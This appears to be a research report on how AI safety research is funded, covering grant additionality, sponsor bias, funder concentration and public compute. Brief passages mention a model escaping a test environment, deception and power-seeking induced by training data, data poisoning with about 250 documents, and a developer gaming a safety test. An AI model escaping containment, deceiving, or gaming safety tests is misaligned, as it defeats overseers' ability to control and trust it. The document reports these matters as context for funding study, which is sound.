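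The size of this effect depends on how strongly people respond to pay. Suppose a field spends all its money on salaries, and a 1% rise in pay brings in ε% more researchers. Then a share ε/(1 + ε) of a small budget increase funds more researchers, and the remaining 1/(1 + ε) raises pay. If ε is 0.5, a 10% budget increase brings in about 3% more researchers and raises everyone's pay by about 7%. If ε is 2, it brings in about 7% more researchers and raises pay by about 3%. A funder that has to act within a year will usually face a lower ε than one that can wait for students to train.

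Grant money spent on higher pay isn't always wasted. Howell and Brown, in *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?*, found that when small firms won government research grants, the raises went to existing employees, with more going to those who had been there longest. Howell's explanation is that firms short of cash had in effect borrowed from their staff, by paying them less at first in return for more later, and the grant helped the firms repay them. The raises paid for work already done, but a firm that broke such promises might have lost the people it needed for its next project.

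This hypothetical example combines the effects of displacement and higher pay. A foundation gives a laboratory $1 million. Other donors then give it $400,000 less, so the laboratory gains $600,000. It spends 15% of that, or $90,000, on higher pay for the same work. The remaining $510,000 pays for new research, so the foundation has spent $1.96 for each dollar of new research.

The share that goes to higher pay is a guess. If Goolsbee's estimate applied here, the $600,000 would buy only $400,000 to about $460,000 of research. Other laboratories in the field might also have to raise pay to keep their staff. If they spend $100 million a year on salaries and raise them by 0.5%, they lose $500,000 worth of research, nearly as much as the grant added. But if the higher salaries attract good people from outside the field, some of the extra pay buys something useful.

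### Changing subject and having time to fail

A funder that wants more work on a neglected subject can train new people or persuade established scientists to switch. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH grants for specific topics to estimate the cost of switching, and found that it took a lot of money to get scientists to change their research even slightly. The targeted grants also attracted more productive scientists, which may have made up for the extra cost. A funder trying to bring established machine-learning professors into AI safety should therefore expect to pay for more than the experiments.

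Long grants make it easier for researchers to take risks. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared life scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who had NIH grants. The institute tolerated early failure and gave its scientists great freedom, while NIH had shorter review cycles and expected scientists to deliver what they had promised. The institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and explored more new subjects. However, the institute picks people it considers exceptional, and the study could not compare applicants just above and below a funding cutoff, so some of the difference may come from how the institute selects scientists.

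Freedom to choose the project helped in a military programme too. The US Air Force had long asked small firms for very specific things, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions in which firms could propose anything they thought it needed. Howell and three colleagues found that winning an open competition made firms more likely to raise venture capital, patent their work and have the military adopt it. Winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on any of these. This was partly because the open competitions attracted newer firms, but firms that entered both kinds also gained more from the open one. AI Forge works from a government list of problems, so it risks having as little effect as the conventional competitions if that list becomes too detailed.

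A grant is therefore most likely to add research if it goes to a new team that can't easily raise money elsewhere, if more people are available to do the work, and if the team has time to recover from a failed first idea. These conditions are hard to meet together because the newest teams have the least to show a funder, and a funder that tolerates failure for five years will also pay some weak researchers for that long.

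### What AI companies were already doing

A funder can reduce the risk of paying for work that would have happened anyway by looking at what research AI companies do themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers sorted each paper into the category that fit it best. They also considered whether companies had reasons to do more in future, such as a better reputation, easier compliance with the law or a more useful product.

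| Topic | Papers | Expected company effort after 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving training from human feedback | 31 | No clear reason to fall much |
| Interpretability | 19 | No clear reason to fall much |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | No clear reason to fall much |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 9 | No clear reason to fall much |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | Some increase |
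| Honesty | 3 | Some increase |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | Some increase |
| New kinds of AI that are safe by design | 2 | Little increase |
| Building small models with deliberate faults, to study them | 1 | Little increase |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 | Little increase |
| Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 0 | Some increase |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. Training from human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful, so companies would probably have paid for it without outside encouragement. At the other end of the table, a company that deliberately builds a deceptive model may alarm the public, and plaintiffs could use the experiment against it in court if a similar fault later harms someone. If systems from several companies cause an accident together,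 nobody may know whom to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent it.

A funder can't tell from the topic alone whether a grant is needed. Research on human feedback was crowded as a whole, but companies had little reason to pursue the more speculative work, such as having two AI systems argue while a person judges the debate. A funder could add research there. Tests for dangerous abilities are also worth funding, because a company may be tempted to write a test that its own model will pass. But even when companies neglect a topic, someone else may already be funding it. Companies neglected safe-by-design work, for example, but the British government was already spending £59 million on one branch of it, mathematical guarantees of safety.

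Published papers are also an imperfect measure of effort. Companies may keep research on robustness secret because it could help attackers. The search also missed relevant DeepMind work on interacting AI systems, for instance because the first author worked elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues warn that their count can't identify good funding opportunities by itself, since it doesn't show which topics are promising.

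The count is now more than two years old, and at least two of the gaps seem to have narrowed. Google DeepMind joined the funders who offered up to $10 million in 2026 for research on interacting AI systems. Delaney and colleagues also predicted that companies would take up control research if outsiders showed that it was promising. OpenAI's new monitoring of its own models resembles that research, which began outside the three companies. But OpenAI expanded its safeguards after a model escaped from a test environment, so it is hard to say how much credit the earlier funders deserve. A grant for control research was probably more likely to add research in 2023 than it would be now.

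### Near misses, pay and hiring in AI safety

There seems to be no published causal study of AI safety grants. Nobody can say with confidence what percentage of the field's money pays for research that would otherwise not exist, and we can't infer it from the results for medicine and energy.

Funders have some of the data such a study would need. According to Manifund, the Corrigibility Research Fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Someone could find out whether the next eight on the list found another funder, did the work unpaid, joined an AI company or gave up. Without that information, the fund knows what its winners produced but not how much of it the grants caused. Eight winners are also too few to separate the effect of the money from luck, so several funders would have to combine their records.

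SFF's 2026 round produced another group of near misses, applicants whom evaluators recommended but whose grants never went ahead because of problems in the process. Evaluators liked both these applicants and the winners, but comparing the two groups could exaggerate what SFF's grants achieved. If the fund held some applicants back because their work was controversial, they may also have had more trouble raising money elsewhere.

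Most AI safety applicants can try several funders. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund and other platforms, so a researcher may reach a second funder with little extra work. Having several funders probably means fewer good projects go unfunded because one person disliked them. It also means the effect of any single fund may look small, as it did for NIH, even if the funds together make a large difference.

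The evidence on pay is only suggestive. The average grant has grown. SFF's average recommendation rose from about $390,000 across 88 grants in 2025 to $549,000 across 115 in its main 2026 round. Coefficient Giving's fund for the transition to powerful AI listed 189 grants in 2025, averaging $1.7 million, and 75 by the start of November 2026, averaging $3.2 million. Higher salaries for the same amount of work could explain these increases, but so could projects that are larger, last longer or need more compute, and all three are plausible.

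Advertised salaries also don't show whether a grant adds research. The company that runs SFF's grant rounds advertises remote engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000, but the people it hires might have accepted less.

Funders think capable people are scarce. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind to find founders for new AI safety organisations, offering between $200,000 and $2 million at the earliest stage and potentially more than $200 million later. The early awards fit the lesson from small energy companies fairly well. They will add more if the founders come from outside the field, for example from software companies, than if they leave existing safety laboratories, where their vacancies may take months to fill.

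Funders could answer some of these questions with a cheap experiment. Suppose several of them together have 80 borderline applicants and money for 40. They could choose the 40 by lottery, then follow all 80 for three years and record their jobs, later grants and published work. If 30 of the 40 rejected applicants carried out their proposed projects with someone else's money, about three quarters of the borderline grants were probably not needed for the projects they funded. The funders would still have to check whether the replacement money would otherwise have gone to another safety project.

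## Whether funders change what is studied and found

Research that would not exist without a grant can still mislead the public. A sponsor may bias a study so that a product looks safer than it is. It may also steer research away from topics it would rather not know about, even if every study is accurate. Other scientists can sometimes catch a biased result by repeating the study, but a missing study is much harder to notice.

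### Biased results in medicine

The best evidence on whether funders affect what studies find comes from medicine, where companies pay for many trials of their own drugs and devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and four colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with other studies.

The review's main measure is the risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 50% of other studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did.

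| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Adequate blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

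The interval for harms runs from well below 1 to well above it, so those four papers are not enough to tell whether sponsors affect what studies find about side effects. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products work and low on overall conclusions.

Companies may mostly sponsor trials of drugs that they have good reason to think will work, which would produce some of these favourable results without any bias. Cochrane concluded that sponsorship does lead to better results, but a comparison of existing studies can't completely rule out this explanation. Better drugs wouldn't explain the fourth row, though, which shows that sponsored studies were less likely to draw conclusions that fit their own results. If 90 of every 100 independent studies drew conclusions that fit, only about 75 of every 100 sponsored studies did.

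Sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means hiding from patients or doctors who is getting which treatment. A reader who checked only whether a trial was well run would therefore miss the bias. For example, a sponsor could run a trial well but compare its drug with a weak rival.

The effect may be larger in other fields. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a paper on natural language processing research, cites an analysis of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely as studies without industry funding to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

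People who test AI models have as much freedom in designing their tests as people who design drug trials. If a model succeeds at a dangerous hacking task in 10% of attempts, a tester who allows ten attempts has a 65% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, compared with 10% for a tester who allows only one. Both tests are honest, but a developer might prefer to pay for the test with one attempt. A donor who fears a catastrophe might prefer the test with ten, or might fund whichever team designs the most alarming scenario. The medical evidence is about companies, so it can't show how strongly a worried donor would affect the findings.

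### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute about a sponsor's influence on an AI test concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the nonprofit Epoch AI released in November 2024. Epoch kept most of the problems secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

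In January 2025, Epoch confirmed that OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions. Some mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was holding back a separate set to check the scores independently.

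None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. But outsiders could not check a verbal promise, and a company that can see a test can use it to choose between versions of a model, even without training on the problems. OpenAI's money may well have made a better benchmark possible, so the grant could meet the additionality condition while making the first results harder to trust. The same arrangement could be more dangerous for a safety test than for FrontierMath, which measures mathematical ability, because a developer that has the answers could train a model to pass the safety test without making it safe.

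A sponsor that sees the results early can also influence a study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) advises reviewers to be careful when company scientists may have had a "first look" at the findings, because those scientists could then quietly change or abandon the study. Researchers can make this harder by publishing their plan before they start, so that others notice if the results never appear.

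### When private money replaces public money

It is harder to show that funders change which questions researchers study, because researchers also choose their funders. A professor who takes money from a chip company may have wanted to work on chips anyway. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* notes that there is little causal evidence on whether funding changes the direction of research, and that most existing studies are about health.

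Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, addressed this problem by studying sudden cuts in government funding. Using records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, they identified narrow fields in which federal funding temporarily fell by at least 40%. They compared researchers who had relied on funding in those fields with researchers whose fields had no such cut.

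After a cut, researchers' total funding fell by 14%. In fields where companies already paid for some research, private funding rose by 29%, which made up for part of the loss. The research changed as well:

- Researchers published about 15% less, and the losses were mainly in basic research and in papers that other scientists would have cited often.
- Their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, from a low base of about 2 in 1,000 a year. The extra patents tended to be of lower quality.
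- Their chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80% of the average.

When a private company ended up owning a patent, it was also a funder of the university's research more than 40% of the time, compared with the 1.6% expected from random matching. Babina and colleagues also examined contracts and found that companies usually get broad rights to the results of research they sponsor, while federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish or commercialise their work.

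This is much stronger evidence of cause than a comparison between company-funded and government-funded professors. Researchers whose grants were about to run out changed the most, as expected if the cuts were responsible. Patenting and company founding in the same areas didn't change in the wider economy, so a general decline in those technologies is an unlikely explanation. The overall fall in publications is less certain. Unlike the fall in highly cited and basic research, it was no longer statistically significant when the economists allowed for similarities between researchers in the same department or field.

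The cuts changed both the amount of money and where it came from, so the study can't fully separate the two effects. But a shortage of money alone would not explain why patenting rose, and the economists think the companies' contracts are the most likely reason. The lesson for AI safety is therefore limited, because a foundation that makes no claim on the results has no similar reason to push researchers towards patents, while a developer that asks for ownership or approval does.

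### Company money in AI research

The closest thing to causal evidence within AI comes from people who work for a university and a company at the same time. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) identified 3,965 of them and compared the papers each wrote with a company team and with a university team. At top AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations, against 38 for other papers. Most of that gap arose because companies attract researchers whose work would be cited often anyway. Among papers by the same person, company involvement still raised citations by 12% to 44%, depending on the method.

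The company papers were also more likely to cover subjects close to the company's business, such as language processing, and less likely to apply AI to medicine, biochemistry or physics. Yue's explanation is that companies provide computers, data and engineers but limit the choice of project. Those limits matter little to a researcher whose interests match the company's, but they would probably matter much more to someone who wants to study a question the company dislikes. The comparison isn't perfect, because researchers may take their best ideas to whichever team has more computing power. It also concerns employment, so a grant without conditions could have a smaller effect.

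In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and two co-authors used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences to identify who funded them. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

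These numbers show only an association, and Yue's results suggest that much of it comes from companies choosing strong researchers. Company-funded papers cited one another only about 2% more than other papers did, which is weak support for the idea that company money has created a separate research community. The data end in 2022, before most of the recent growth in spending on AI.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise once people use a model, such as bad medical advice, persuasion or false information. Universities had come to do almost all of the research on bias.

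However, the universities' share was only 6%, so company incentives can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues point out that outside researchers lack data on how people use AI products. If a foundation offered a professor $1 million to study whether chatbots make users dependent, the professor would still need conversations that only the developer has. The study used an AI model to sort the papers. It compared where authors worked, not who funded them, so it can't show what would happen if a university replaced a company grant with an independent one.

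Social media research may be a warning for AI safety research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals such as *Science* and *Nature*. About 49% had at least one author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, through funding, employment or joint work with employees. The 10% of authors with the most years of support and collaboration accounted for 79% of all such years.

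Papers on why people share misinformation were especially likely to have industry ties, while papers on how the platforms themselves work were less likely to. This fits the fear that companies prefer research that blames users, but companies could also have simply chosen partners who already studied users. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Independent experts can be hard to find, since authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had industry ties. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had an editor with such ties.

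### Money and attention in AI safety

An online data set from 2026 was built to compare funding with scientific attention in AI safety itself. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, important papers and the founding of organisations. It measures attention by counting preprints with certain phrases in their titles or abstracts. For each topic, it compares papers per dollar with the average for the field.

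By this measure, interpretability has 37 times as many papers as would be expected from its roughly $1 million in grants. Governance and scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems too capable for people to check directly, have fewer papers than expected. Grants for work on controlling untrustworthy models came before most of the papers on it, but interpretability research grew quickly with very little dedicated grant money. If this is right, funders lead researchers to some subjects but have little to do with the growth of others.

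The numbers are too rough for a funder to use in deciding where to spend its next dollar. The data set's $764 million in grants comes from only 79 entries, while Coefficient Giving's fund for the transition to powerful AI listed 189 grants in 2025 alone. The $1 million for interpretability leaves out general support for organisations that work on it, companies' spending on their own teams, and a $50 million investment in the interpretability company Goodfire. Some government entries are budgets that may not have been spent, and some papers appear under several topics. A governance grant may also pay for advice to lawmakers, which would never be published as a preprint.

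Even with perfect data, finding out whether the money caused the papers would require comparing topics that received unexpected money with similar topics that did not, much as Babina and colleagues did with funding cuts.

### When a donor leaves

A funder has more influence over what researchers study if they can't get money elsewhere. One way to measure how concentrated funding is would be to square each funder's share of the total, add the squares and divide 1 by the result. Ten equal funders would score 10. The 13 funders in the table at the start score just under 2 for 2025 and about 3 for 2026, so the field has become less dependent on Coefficient, but its funding is still concentrated. If Coefficient cut its 2026 commitments by a fifth, the field would lose about as much as the eight smallest funders together expected to give.

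The calculation treats Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) as separate, although Dustin Moskovitz supplied 46% of SFF's main round. It also uses 2026 figures that include targets and estimates, so the improvement may turn out smaller.

The FTX Future Fund showed how quickly a major donor can disappear. Funded by people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, it made at least $18.7 million in named grants for AI safety between February and August 2022, and perhaps $32 million in all. When FTX collapsed that November, the grants stopped and some recipients had to give money back, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research.

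Redwood Research had received $6.6 million from the FTX fund that July, but it also received $10.7 million that year from Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy. Having a second funder made the loss of the FTX fund easier to survive. The loss also left organisations like Redwood with one fewer funder to turn to if they disagreed with Coefficient.

Funders can withdraw for more ordinary reasons. According to Manifund, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund has announced no new recipients since December 2025 and appears to be winding down. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, gave $1.2 million in 2025, and closed the following summer. Its departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. Large foundations may find such grants among the most awkward to make.

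Funding can be hard to predict even when a fund is growing. SFF expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round, but recommended $63 million. One part of the round, the Freedom Track, received $31 million after an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. People planning projects in the spring could not have known how much money there would be. The head of the company that runs the round admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators.

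Funders can also withdraw support after announcing it. Three days after announcing a recommendation to fund a researcher, SFF withdrew it over his public statements. He had already received a smaller, faster grant, but the donors decided not to pay the rest. Private donors are free to decide whom they support, and SFF was not objecting to a research finding. But a recipient who had hired someone on the day of the announcement would have had trouble paying them. A contract that lets a funder stop payment only for specific reasons, such as fraud, would protect recipients better. Under such a contract, a funder that wants to avoid supporting someone whose conduct it finds seriously objectionable would have to check before signing.

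### Letting someone else choose the projects

Britain's Alignment Project takes money from AI companies, but the government's AI Security Institute chooses the projects. The institute lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers. The others include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, and philanthropic funders and investors such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures.

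The first round awarded more than £27 million to about 60 projects in eight countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The contribution became public on the same day as the first awards, so it probably had little influence on what those applicants proposed.

This arrangement makes it harder for a company to reward a friendly professor or reject a critic. It has less effect on the choice of questions. The project funds alignment research, so someone who wants to study whether a company should stop building a model may not qualify. A board of outside experts guides the project's "direction and research focus", and one of them is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Excluding everyone with a tie to industry would probably deprive the board of useful expertise, but members could leave the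 room when a decision affects their employer.

The institute also needs access to the companies' models. UK AISI tells job applicants that its staff have priority access to top AI models. If companies can withdraw that access, the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if they have no say over grants. A legal right of access would remove that reason.

Whatever the selection rule, further grants may not be offered. In February 2026, the UK government said a second round would open that summer. The project later said on its website that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had spent months preparing for the second round would have had to look for other funding.

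### Giving up shares and refusing money

Coefficient's default rule of giving away its shares in AI and biosecurity companies could soon involve a lot of money, though nobody knows what the shares will be worth. Coefficient plans to invest several hundred million dollars in such companies by the end of 2027, according to Manifund, which cites the Against Malaria Foundation, the recipient of the shares.

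The rule removes the most obvious conflict, but it is only a default, and it doesn't cover shares that a donor might own privately. Coefficient could also still benefit from the value of the shares by donating them in place of cash. If it had planned to give the malaria charity $50 million in cash and gave $50 million in shares instead, it could spend the cash on something else. It could address this by publishing how much it would have given the charity anyway.

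Astralis is stricter about its funding sources, refusing money from major AI companies and their employees and also from governments and political parties active in AI policy. It has well over a dozen donors in several countries and says none of them dominates. This independence matters especially because Astralis is considering whether to fund work on the oversight of AI companies, where recipients may need to criticise a developer without worrying about its reaction.

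An investor with a large stake in an AI company could still give to Astralis under the rule as described, unless the foundation also checks donors' investments. The rule also has a drawback, since AI company employees are among the people most likely to have both money and an interest in safety. A foundation that refuses company money can still have its own preferences. Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited requests, so researchers still depend on its staff to notice them.

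### Disclosure and the right to publish

Disclosure takes little effort, but it works badly when it depends on authors to report their own ties. In the social media research that Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied, fewer than half of the papers with ties to industry disclosed them anywhere. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie recent enough for the journal's rules to cover. The true figure may be higher, because the public records the researchers used captured only 14% of the years in which editors' CVs showed company funding.

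Some of these omissions may be innocent, because scientists disagree about whether past funding or joint work counts as a competing interest. A better system would require funders to publish their grants, so that readers could check an author's statement. AI safety funders publish theirs unevenly. Coefficient has a public database, but Manifund found that it omitted the $160 million for Resolution and more than $70 million for Redwood, both of which Coefficient had announced elsewhere. Manifund, which keeps its own database, estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million, but can match only 9% of that to particular grants.

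Disclosure also can't fix a bad study. Readers who learn that a developer paid for a test know to be careful, but they still can't tell whether the result is wrong. For that, they need the test itself, or at least enough detail for another expert to repeat it. Announcing OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath on the first day would have let the mathematicians decide whether to take part, but it would not have shown whether OpenAI had used the answers.

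The right to publish is more useful if the contract states it clearly. A developer may have a good reason to see a report before publication, for example to remove instructions for a cyberattack. The contract could give the developer 30 days to object to specific passages and let an outside expert settle disagreements. Without a deadline, the developer could delay an embarrassing report until the model was out of date. The Foresight Institute's recent grants for AI safety and science required recipients to make all their work open source, which prevents such delays but would be a poor rule for research on biological weapons.

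### Having several independent funders

None of these rules helps a researcher whose question is unpopular with funders, but having several funders does. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of supporting an unpopular but valuable project. If five funders decide independently, the project has a 67% chance of getting support from at least one. If all five rely on the same adviser, its chance could remain at 20%.

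For this reason, new funds with familiar donors and advisers may add less variety than their number suggests. SFF spreads decisions in another way, by giving each of about 40 people a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants, so an applicant needs to convince only one of them. The money still comes from the same few donors, and SFF still chooses who holds the budgets, but one person's dislike of an idea is less likely to keep it from being funded.

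Having several funders also gives bad projects more chances of getting money. If four funders reject an experiment because it could help someone build a weapon, a fifth may still pay for it. Funders can warn each other about dangerous research without sharing every judgement about which ideas are promising. They would need to keep those warnings narrow, because a general list of people to avoid would let one funder's judgement block a researcher's funding elsewhere, which is the problem that having several funders is supposed to solve.

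## Who gains from compute grants and public computers

Researchers with a cash grant can buy computing time from any supplier, while those given free computing time have to use the donor's machines, under the donor's rules and often with the donor's software. A gift of compute can therefore give the donor more influence than a cash gift of the same value. But some safety research is impossible without a large machine, and few universities have one.

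### What the computing time is for

Some safety research is cheap, such as asking a finished chatbot many questions and studying its answers. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits for this kind of work. Training a model costs far more, and two projects on Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public supercomputer, show why safety researchers sometimes need to do it.

Geodesic Research wanted to know whether training a model on many stories about deceptive AI makes it behave worse. It couldn't control what a commercial chatbot was trained on, so it built its own models from scratch and included in their training data invented news, research articles and fiction that showed AI in a good or bad light. According to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, the negative portrayals led to deception and power-seeking, and the positive ones had the opposite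 effect even when they made up only 0.1% of the data.

In the other project, the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied how much malicious text an attacker would need to plant a hidden flaw in a model. The team found that about 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes, although many researchers had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more. Discovering this required training models of different sizes, which multiplied the computing bill.

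Retraining an existing model is cheaper than building one, and researchers can use it to study other questions, such as whether a safeguard survives deliberate attempts to remove it. But free chip time alone is not enough, because they also need the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or a service that can change them.

### How far behind universities are

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of compute, especially work on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Academics increasingly studied models that companies had already trained. The paper warned that outsiders would be less able to scrutinise the most influential systems, and recommended publicly funded computers, with priority for work on safety, security and interpretability.

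Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Britain, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the government's guide, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, notes that Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips through a single agreement with SpaceX. That is about 40 times as many as Isambard-AI has.

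The gap is much wider for a single project. In *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that allocates time on Isambard-AI, offered projects up to 150,000 chip-hours each over six months, enough to run about 34 chips continuously. Anthropic's 220,000 chips could supply as many hours in about 41 minutes, although the two sets of chips may differ in speed. A few British projects get more, including one team that has used over half a million hours to build language models for Welsh, Gaelic and other British languages.

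Public computers of this size can still support studies like the two on Isambard-AI, where a smaller model is enough to reveal something about how models learn.

### Who owns the machines and who chooses the users

Governments and companies have tried several ways of giving researchers compute.

| | UK's AI Research Resource | US National AI Research Resource pilot | Tinker grants |
|---|---|---|---|
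| Machines | Publicly funded, run by universities | Government machines plus company donations | Run by the company that gives the credits |
| Choice of users | UKRI | The National Science Foundation and its partners | The company |
| Publication | Some projects publish openly; firms can develop products | Main branch meant for open research | Open licence if published, but often only with the company's approval |

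The AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller machine at Cambridge. Researchers and companies in Britain can use the AIRR for free if UKRI approves their project. The government later announced £36 million to expand the Cambridge site sixfold (DSIT, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*). It has also committed £1 billion to make the programme at least 20 times larger by 2030, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026).

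Olson reports that about three quarters of Isambard-AI's time goes to academic research and the rest to companies, mostly small ones. The startup Cosine is using the computer to train a language model that it plans to offer to banks, phone companies and weapons manufacturers. British customers may benefit from having a domestic supplier. But Cosine isn't doing safety research, and it gets its compute free while other applicants are turned away.

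The consultancy London Economics evaluated AIRR's early phase for the government. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects and that the great majority of surveyed users thought the benefits outweighed the trouble of getting access. About two fifths of surveyed users said the computing time had led to new innovations, products or services.

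The evaluators were also supposed to find out whether the programme had led to safer AI, according to BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*. Salmon's account of their findings gives no figure for the share of time spent on safety. Two of the University of Bristol's ten success stories are safety projects, but a university picks such stories for their variety and appeal, so we can't infer the share from them.

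Demand has grown quickly. London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the period it studied, though it saw signs of a shortage ahead. According to the University of Bristol, Isambard-AI had served around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users by its first anniversary in July 2026, and every call for applications had been oversubscribed. Olson reports that it runs at over 90% of capacity, with a little left free to prevent long queues, and that applicants for some projects have asked for ten times the time available. High use doesn't show that the compute goes to the most valuable work, because a free service attracts applicants who would never have paid for it.

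Better evidence comes from a May 2026 survey, in which 87% of users said they were doing work they couldn't have done without free access. If they were right, most of the computing time met the additionality condition. However, people who depend on a free machine have a good reason to say they need it. UKRI could check their answers by following up with rejected applicants.

A companion report to the evaluation estimated that British spending on AI compute returns £6 for every £1 spent. That estimate covers economic returns from AI compute in general, so it helps little in judging safety work, whose main benefit is avoided harm.

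### The American mixture

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) started as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation ran it with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners, mostly companies and nonprofits. Researchers could apply for time on government supercomputers or for resources that companies had donated. Nvidia promised $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the pilot's first priorities.

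Combining public computers with donated computing lets a government offer newer machines than it owns, and a researcher who dislikes one supplier's terms may be able to use another's. It also gives donors a say in what the public program offers. If Microsoft donates credits that only work on its cloud, the National Science Foundation can choose who receives them but can't exchange them for time on other machines.

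Britain is moving in the same direction. In November 2025, the government began looking for commercial cloud services to add to AIRR (Find a Tender, 2025). By July 2026, *AI Research Resource* (2025), the programme's official page, included a call for cloud access. The same page has guidance on distributed peer review, in which applicants judge each other's proposals. This reduces the influence of officials and suppliers, though it relies on competitors to judge each other fairly.

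### Credits from a supplier

In August 2026, just after releasing its Inkling models with open weights, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for retraining models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists serious questions the company wants answered: whether safeguards can survive deliberate tampering, how training on a narrow harmful task can make a model misbehave more widely, and how much danger an open model adds beyond what criminals can already do.

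In *Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines Lab promised to review proposals within a week of the September deadline, while OpenAI reviews applications for its much smaller credits only every three months. The lab also offers up to six months of support with regular check-ins, which could save a small team a lot of time.

The conditions in Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) are less attractive. The company picks the recipients at its sole discretion. Recipients keep ownership of their papers and data, and must use an open licence if they publish. But they need the company's written approval before publishing anything that uses or builds on its materials, or that mentions the company. Those materials include components of its services, so the rule could cover most papers from Tinker grants.

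Suppose a team finds that an hour of retraining strips Inkling of all its safeguards. The programme asks researchers to look for this kind of weakness, and other users of the model would want to know about it. The company could refuse to let the team publish, or not answer, since the terms set no deadline for its reply. The team would also need approval to acknowledge the grant in its paper, so the terms could hinder disclosure of the grant.

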